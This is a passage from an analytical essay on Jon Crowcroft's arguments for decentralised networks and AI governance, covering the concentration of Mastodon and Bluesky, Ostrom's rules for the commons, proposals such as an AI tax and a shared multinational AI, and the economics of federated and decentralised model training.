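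By January 2026 Crowcroft was proposing to reuse the identifiers of Bluesky, another Twitter-like network. These identifiers follow a standard for decentralised identity, but almost all of them depend on one directory. Bluesky's developers acknowledged in AT Protocol's *Protocol Check-in (Fall 2025)* (2025) that the company owned and operated this directory and planned to hand it to an independent Swiss association. AT Protocol (2026) reported progress on the handover the following spring.

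### What would make people take part

Crowcroft wrote in 2023 that Databox and a similar project called HAT were "somewhat" successful, but neither became a platform that Mastodon or Matrix could simply adopt. He blamed poor manageability. A cloud company can update vast numbers of machines because only a few organisations run them, while home systems have a different owner in every house. In his 2026 slides, he proposes delivering the software through web browsers, which is how video calling spread. He also suggests starting with volunteers who record wildlife, since nobody expects to make much money from that.

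In the 2023 post, Crowcroft also asks what the five other households would get out of it. He argues that the cloud becomes cheaper per person as it grows, but at the edge each new user adds to everyone's burden. In his 2024 slides he is more optimistic, pointing out that each person brings their own equipment. Both can be true, but only if people contribute as much as they use. With six copies of everything, the average household would have to provide six times the storage its own data takes up.

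Rosenthal thinks any network that strangers can join freely will become centralised for economic reasons. Such a network has to make participation expensive, because otherwise one attacker could cheaply pose as thousands of members. It then has to reimburse honest members for the expense, and whoever can operate most cheaply at scale earns the most and grows. In Bitcoin, one group of operators came to control more than 51% of the computing power. This argument doesn't apply to Crowcroft's networks of friends, because they rely on trust instead of expense, but they can't grow by admitting strangers.

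### The record of Mastodon and Bluesky

Gareth Tyson, one of the manifesto's three authors, also worked on the 2019 Mastodon study, whose findings cast doubt on the claim that such systems stay decentralised. Its detailed analysis found that the largest 5% of servers had 90.6% of the users, though its summary reports less concentration, with 10% of servers hosting almost half of the users. Three hosting networks accounted for 62% of users, and Amazon alone hosted more than 30% of users on 6% of the servers.

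Raman and colleagues then simulated server failures. Without extra copies, losing the ten servers with the most posts would remove 62.69% of all posts. If every follower's server kept a permanent, searchable copy, the loss would fall to 2.1%. Copies on randomly chosen servers worked better. After the loss of 25 large servers, 95% of posts survived if followers' servers held copies, and 99.2% survived if one randomly chosen server did. Random placement did better because followers cluster on the same popular servers, and 9.7% of posts came from people with no followers on other servers. Crowcroft's plan to store copies with friends could have a similar problem. Friends are easier to trust than strangers, but they often live in the same town and use the same broadband company, so their machines are more likely to fail together.

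Mastodon has grown since then, but its users are still unevenly spread across servers. By February 2025, it and the networks it communicates with had over 15 million users on 22,000 servers, according to *Understanding Decentralized Social Feed Curation on Mastodon* (2025). *Federating Governance* (2026) examined 6,660 Mastodon servers and again found a few very large ones among many small ones, even after excluding mastodon.social, the default choice for newcomers. In *Fediverse Sharing* (2025), 63.1% of 20,456 Mastodon users were on mastodon.social, but the sample included only people who had interacted with Threads, Meta's rival network, so it may not be typical.

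Bluesky is more concentrated. *AT Protocol PLC directory counter* (2026) counted about 61 million accounts on the company's own servers in April 2026 and about 23 million elsewhere. About 22 million of the accounts elsewhere were bots on a single server. Excluding those bots, the company hosted roughly 98% of accounts.

But Bluesky users can leave more easily. *The Activist's Guide to the Decentralized Social Universe* (2026) explains that a Mastodon user who changes servers loses data, whereas a Bluesky user keeps all their posts and followers. This matters because Crowcroft's standard had softened by 2023, when he wrote that the key point is who controls access, not where the machines are, and that decentralised keys with "somewhat centralised, but migratable services" would do for now.

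Bluesky does not yet meet even this standard. The company holds the keys that authorise a move, and unless users add their own, it could in theory stop them from leaving. The blogger Rob found that only 157 of 4,093,781 accounts on its servers had a key added by the user.

### Guifi and the rules of the commons

Crowcroft responds to this record by arguing that decentralised systems need suitable institutions as well as suitable software. The manifesto's example is Guifi, a network that people in Catalonia began building to connect their own communities to the internet. Members plan and own it collectively. It is a not-for-profit network, but it charges for use, and the charges help maintain the shared equipment. Crowcroft and colleagues describe such collectives as "relatively stable", without giving figures. They contrast Guifi with Mastodon, where many operators donate their time and machines.

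The 2026 slides raise the question of whether people can trust a commons to last, and cite eight rules by Elinor Ostrom, a political economist who studied shared fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems. The slides don't list the rules, which come from her 1990 book *Governing the Commons*. Lasting commons tend to have clear boundaries, rules that suit local conditions, members who can change those rules, monitors who answer to the members, penalties that start small, easy ways to settle disputes, and governments that let the community organise itself. Large commons also contain smaller ones, each with its own responsibilities.

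Shared storage and bandwidth fit this model, even if data itself does not, because one household's use leaves less for the others. Small initial penalties would also improve on ostracism, the only sanction in Crowcroft's slides. Mastodon already has some of this. The servers in *Federating Governance* had 28,910 rules in total, about four each, but these cover community moderation and don't oblige anyone to pay for a server or keep copies of a neighbour's data.

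Ostrom's rules could help a small server survive, but they would not stop newcomers from choosing the largest one. Guifi has an advantage here, because its members need a connection where they live and have a reason to maintain the local equipment. Someone joining Mastodon can pick a server anywhere in the world, and the best-known one is the easiest to find.

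## Applying the case to AI, 2023 to 2026

Crowcroft began to apply his case to AI in 2023. He has set out his ideas in slides and short essays, several of them with co-authors. They are proposals and opinions, and unlike Haggle and Databox, they have no working system behind them.

### Small models in the pocket

In 2023 Crowcroft and the journalist Wendy Grossman gave a talk about large language models at Gikii, a small conference on law, technology and popular culture. These models learn to write by processing enormous amounts of text, and are the basis of chatbots such as ChatGPT. As Grossman recounts in *Small data* (2023), she and Crowcroft argued that only big, centralised services could collect enough data to build such models, so the business would depend on mass surveillance. They also argued that the data would get worse, because the web was filling up with text written by models,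 and models degrade when they learn from it.

Crowcroft and Grossman preferred small models built from carefully chosen data for a particular purpose, an idea they took from a 2021 paper by Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and others. Such models would need less computing power and raise fewer copyright problems. Their slides, also called *Small data* (Crowcroft and Grossman, 2023), list four possible futures. The first is a federation of personalised servers that each meet a specific need. The second is a personal model that runs on a device in its owner's pocket. The third combines these two, so that personal models share the work of answering a question but not their data. The fourth is a new platform with a new business model, which they left undefined.

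Miranda Mowbray objected in the discussion that companies were already trying to build personal models. She thought building them was impossible without standard data formats, and hard on a large scale even with them.

The idea of pocket models has held up fairly well. Grossman (2024), in *Beware the duck*, noted that small, fine-tuned models could run on a phone. But fine-tuning adapts a model that someone has already trained, usually at much greater expense, so the owner of a pocket model still depends on whoever made the original.

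The slides' forecast about large models was wrong. They predict short-term damage to writers, actors and programmers, but say that in the long term there is "likely to be little change". They cite articles advising programmers to go back to Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site, because code from language models was unreliable. Grossman's column is more cautious and calls it "just possible" that the technology was a dead end.

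Large models have instead become part of ordinary work. OpenAI said in October 2025 that ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users. *Govern the Model, Not Only the Data* (Perry, Boudiaf and colleagues, September 2026) describes generative AI as part of the everyday tools of artists, musicians and writers, such as text editors and audio software. The failed forecast makes Crowcroft's broader concern more pressing, because control over large models would matter little if they had been a dead end.

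### A tax on AI, and an AI at home

In *Towards International Governance of AI*, Crowcroft and Hazem Danny Nakib take large models more seriously. The essay is undated but cites a Royal Society report from 2024. They look at how countries have jointly governed nuclear weapons, radio spectrum, orbits and genetic engineering, and find no precedent for governing intelligence. They are impatient with the usual calls for summits, standards and a new institute, and offer three proposals of their own.

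The first rests on their claim that the value of AI lies mainly in the training data, much of which is public, such as Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. They compare AI companies to the robber barons who enclosed common land and then charged farmers to graze cattle on it.

The comparison is only partly right. A farmer loses the use of a field when someone fences it, but Common Crawl is still there after a company has copied it. Crowcroft made this point in the manifesto when he argued that data isn't property. The company fences off the model instead. The better complaint is that many people contributed to something valuable and a few people collect the rent, which is true whether or not anyone has lost their data.

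Crowcroft and Nakib want to return some of that rent through a tax on the capital value of AI, modelled on the economist Thomas Piketty's proposed wealth tax. A company could pay the government or the people whose data it used, though they admit these people would be hard to identify. It could also pay in kind, by offering free services or maintaining a public version of its product.

To work out how much a company owes, they suggest measuring the entropy of the model's output. A good model, they reason, should produce short answers that are rich in information. If a model gives each possible output x with probability p(x), its entropy in bits is

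H = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

Entropy measures how unpredictable the output is, so it is highest when every output is equally likely. Text made by picking at random from 26 letters and a space has an entropy of log₂ 27, or about 4.75, bits per character. That is the maximum for this alphabet, yet a reader learns nothing from the text. English has lower entropy because its letters are partly predictable.

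The measure also penalises the wrong models. On a question with eight possible answers, a model that always gives the correct one has an entropy of zero, while a model that guesses at random has three bits and would owe more tax. A company could also cut its bill by changing a setting to make the model's word choices more predictable.

Crowcroft and Nakib say that the tax should reflect how "instructive" the output is. Mutual information, which measures how much an answer reduces uncertainty about the truth, would be closer to that. But a tax office would need to know the right answers, and one bit about a medical diagnosis is worth more than one bit of trivia. The case for a tax doesn't depend on entropy, and since they want to tax capital, it would be simpler to tax what investors think the company is worth.

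Their proposal for an "AI Village" would give AI systems a self-governing virtual country, whose inhabitants would need visas to visit humans.

"AI Home" is closer to Crowcroft's earlier work. Each person would have an AI assistant that knows everything about them and works only for them. People would set its rules and values once they were old enough, and would be "fully and entirely responsible for their AI". Families and cultures could make different choices, so the essay calls this a kind of federated governance.

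It doesn't say who would train the assistant or where the assistant would run. Databox kept personal data at home, but Crowcroft and Nakib argue in *Centralization, Decentralization, and Digital Public Infrastructures* that users who hold the encryption keys may not care much where their data is. If so, an assistant could keep its owner's records on rented machines.

Holding the keys doesn't determine who controls the assistant's behaviour, though. The owner can give it instructions but can't tell from its billions of parameters what it learned in training. Under AI Home, the owner would be responsible for faults that only the developer could have prevented. The developer would have to share that responsibility, so the proposal would still involve the company it was meant to do without.

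### A shared AI that nobody dares to attack

A personal assistant doesn't help a country that fears dependence on American or Chinese AI. *An AI eternity service (instead of "sovereign" AI)*, an unsigned blog post from July 2025, proposes a shared multinational system. The post uses Certificate Transparency as an example, as Crowcroft does in the manifesto and in one of the essays with Nakib, but this doesn't prove that he wrote it.

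The name comes from Ross Anderson, a security researcher at Cambridge. In *The Eternity Service*, he proposed copying and scattering data across many machines and hiding who stored what, so that an attacker couldn't easily single out one document to suppress. The blog post describes this as a form of mutually assured destruction and applies it to AI. Several countries would supply the data, training and models for a system that serves "no-one in particular, but everyone in general". A country that withdrew its part or polluted the data would damage itself as much as everyone else.

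The post gives some precedents. Railways and power grids can buy equipment from three suppliers, so that sabotage by one does limited damage. Members cooperatively own LINX, the London internet exchange. In Certificate Transparency, competing organisations keep public logs of the certificates that websites use, which makes tampering easy to detect. None of these requires merging neural networks from different owners, and the post leaves that problem to future research.

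Whether the deterrent works depends on what each country could use instead. Let S be the value of the shared system to a country, F the value of its best alternative and G what it would gain from an attack. If the attack destroys the system, the country is deterred only when

G < S − F.

Suppose S is 100 and G is 30. A country whose alternative is worth 20 would lose 80 to gain 30, so it has good reason to leave the system alone. A country whose own model is worth 90 would lose only 10 for the same gain. The deterrent is therefore weakest against the United States and China, the two countries whose power the post proposes to limit.

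Attackers could also avoid harming themselves by polluting the training data so that the system gives bad answers only in one language or on one topic. Anderson's design makes such selective attacks harder by hiding where each file is, but every member of a shared AI would know what languages the others speak.

The scheme makes more sense among countries without a leading model of their own. Britain is spending heavily to become less dependent, but the £750 million AI supercomputer described in the University of Bristol's *UK Sovereign AI* won't start operating until 2030. Several such countries would get more from a pooled system than from separate ones, but they would still need foreign suppliers. The Bennett School (2025), a public policy school at Cambridge, warns that American export controls, cloud contracts and sanctions already make an unequal relationship possible. A supplier could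 use these against the shared system without joining it.

### Data that stays and a model that leaves

Crowcroft's emphasis on federated learning has changed since the manifesto. In 2020 Crowcroft and colleagues offered it as one way to avoid "relapsing into centralisation", because the data could stay in place while others received only statistics or models. They warned that someone might intercept the intermediate results and recover recent training data. By May 2025 Crowcroft (2025), in *a brief history of governance*, was telling an audience that federated learning "is not decentralised". He repeated the line in his slides for a talk at KTH, a technical university in Stockholm, on 13 January 2026.

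The slides don't explain it. They add that federated and decentralised learning both need coordination, "which is hard", and that federated platforms will have to decentralise somewhat to grow. Crowcroft also lists Flower, a federated learning project, as a possible use of his browser-based software, so he hasn't given up on federated learning.

The arithmetic shows why it can leave control at the centre. In the standard method, device k trains its copy of the model on nₖ examples, which gives it new parameters wₖ. The coordinator then computes

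w = Σ (nₖ / n) wₖ,

where n is the total number of examples. The result w, the model that everyone's data has improved, is on the coordinator's server, and the coordinator decides who may use it.

Perry and colleagues argue that this is the opposite of how federated social networks work, where the community that runs a server decides what it hosts and which other servers it connects to. Their main example of federated learning is Google's keyboard, Gboard.

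Good control over data doesn't automatically extend to the model trained on it. Fifteen British choirs recorded a training set for an exhibition, with a data steward and rules drawn up with legal advisers. The choirs consented to the training, but they don't decide who may adapt the resulting model or what happens to it after the exhibition. An artists' cooperative lets members withdraw work from its shared archive, but there is no equivalent for a trained model, because what it learned from a work can't simply be removed.

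Perry and colleagues conclude that communities need a say in the model itself, including who may modify, deploy or withdraw it. The mathematics allows this, since a cooperative could run the coordinator and own the model weights, w. But federated learning software is built for thousands or millions of devices, and it is unclear how well it would work for twenty studios with very different material.

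### Where the power comes from

In the KTH slides, Crowcroft describes hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest cloud data centres, as "larger than countries/regulators" and says that "capture is almost total". He adds that lay people lack the expertise to understand the technology. In a bullet that ends with a smiley, he says that even the owners of AI systems will stop understanding them as the systems gain agency.

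The claim about size seems to go back to slides from March 2025. In *Emerging Technologies and Emerging Challenges*, Crowcroft (2025) wrote that Apple's market value far exceeds Britain's gross domestic product (GDP), and that some AI start-ups are worth more than the GDP of small nations. These comparisons mix different kinds of quantity, since market value is what investors would pay for all of a company's future profits and GDP is what a country produces in one year. Governments also have powers that companies lack. For example, the House of Lords Library notes that a 2018 law lets the United States require American cloud companies to hand over data even if they store it abroad. "Almost total" capture better describes the position of smaller countries, which can't give such orders.

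The same slides attribute hyperscale to network effects. That explains social networks better than it explains AI, because a language model can be just as useful with one user as with many. More users also bring in more data and revenue, and the revenue now seems to matter more than the data.

Crowcroft's recollections suggest that public data was never scarce. In *Ten Years of Turing* (2025), he says that Edinburgh missed a chance to build the first large language model a decade earlier because of the "cost of storage" for a few terabytes of Common Crawl. That much data now fits on an ordinary disk. If public data were the main source of power, thousands of organisations could compete with OpenAI. By contrast, in *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge*, Luo, Cai and colleagues (2026) count access to private data as one of two bottlenecks that keep smaller institutions out.

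Computing power is the other bottleneck. One training run often needs hundreds of high-end processors with very fast connections between them, and the largest runs need far more. According to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025), the largest runs already drew well over 100 megawatts, enough for about 80,000 households, and could need 5 gigawatts or more by 2030. Fast memory often makes up nearly half the cost of the most advanced chips. Ownership is concentrated too. According to the House of Lords Library, the eight largest cloud companies in the third quarter of 2025 were all American or Chinese, although cloud services include much besides AI.

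Open-weight models let outsiders use AI without paying to train it. The best are Chinese and some months behind the strongest public models, so a user who can afford the hardware doesn't have to accept a large company's terms. But developers can stop releasing open-weight models, and the leading companies have stronger models that they haven't released.

An unreleased model could also give its owner knowledge that nobody else has. For example, Crowcroft's plans depend on users holding their own encryption keys. If such a model found a weakness in widely used encryption, its owner would know better than those users how secure their keys are.

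Moving personal data back to its owners would therefore protect privacy and might limit what companies can learn from private records, but the chips, capital and finished models would stay where they are. To change that, many parties would have to train strong models of their own.

### Training on scattered machines

Kryś and colleagues distinguish two ways of training a model across several sites. In distributed training, one company coordinates data centres that are far apart, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5. In decentralised training, a community contributes the machines and no central body coordinates them. The two differ in the same way as the old telephone monopoly and a network with many owners.

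Methods that reduce communication have made both easier. Normally the processors exchange results after every step of training. With these methods, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites combine their copies, which can cut the communication by a factor of 500. Ordinary internet connections may then be fast enough. Prime Intellect and Nous Research, two start-ups, have each trained models with roughly 10 billion parameters on machines on different continents. The machines training one of these models, INTELLECT-1, synchronised only once every 38 minutes.

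By mid-2025 these models did worse on tests than others of similar size, and no system was fully decentralised. The leading start-ups in the field had together raised about $145 million. Kryś and colleagues expect the hyperscalers to stay ahead, because they can adopt any improvement that helps their smaller rivals and would still have more chips.

Recent work by universities is still far from decentralised training of large models. Luo and colleagues trained GPT-2 Medium and a one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 across several university sites. Training was stable, but these are small models, and GPT-2 dates from 2019. The sites also communicated through a central cloud server. Luo and colleagues consider a simple peer-to-peer network unrealistic because many institutions' firewalls block incoming connections. Like the mail servers in the manifesto's history, the sites needed something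 central to reach each other.

If decentralised training did catch up, it would make the largest AI systems harder to oversee. Governments can oversee them partly because they need big data centres, which are easy to find and can be switched off. Even an open-weight model needs data centres to run on a large scale. A true peer-to-peer network would have no single operator to hold responsible and no obvious off-switch. A developer could also split a training run between several cloud companies to stay below the size at which regulation applies.

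The reply is that concentrated AI is also dangerous. Kryś and colleagues note that cheap, collectively owned models could protect people and countries from losing economic and political power to a few providers. They don't take a side, but they suggest that governments may not need to intervene if decentralised AI stays well behind the leading models and society develops adequate defences. But models that far behind would do little to limit the leading companies' power.

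Crowcroft has sympathised with both concerns. In *We need the Asilomar Conference for AI*, on an undated slide that cites a paper from March 2026, he writes that "this stuff is too dangerous to let loose". At Asilomar in 1975, biologists agreed on safety rules for genetic engineering. The slide is partly a joke, since he also suggests the war against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels. Still, anyone who believes AI is too dangerous to let loose has a reason to object to AI without an off-switch, whoever owns it.

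Ownership can still be decentralised when the machines are all in one place. Universities or countries could jointly own a data centre and the models they train there, much as LINX's members own their exchange. Inspectors would know where the data centre was, and the owners could agree in advance on who may shut it down. They would still have to pay for the chips and electricity.
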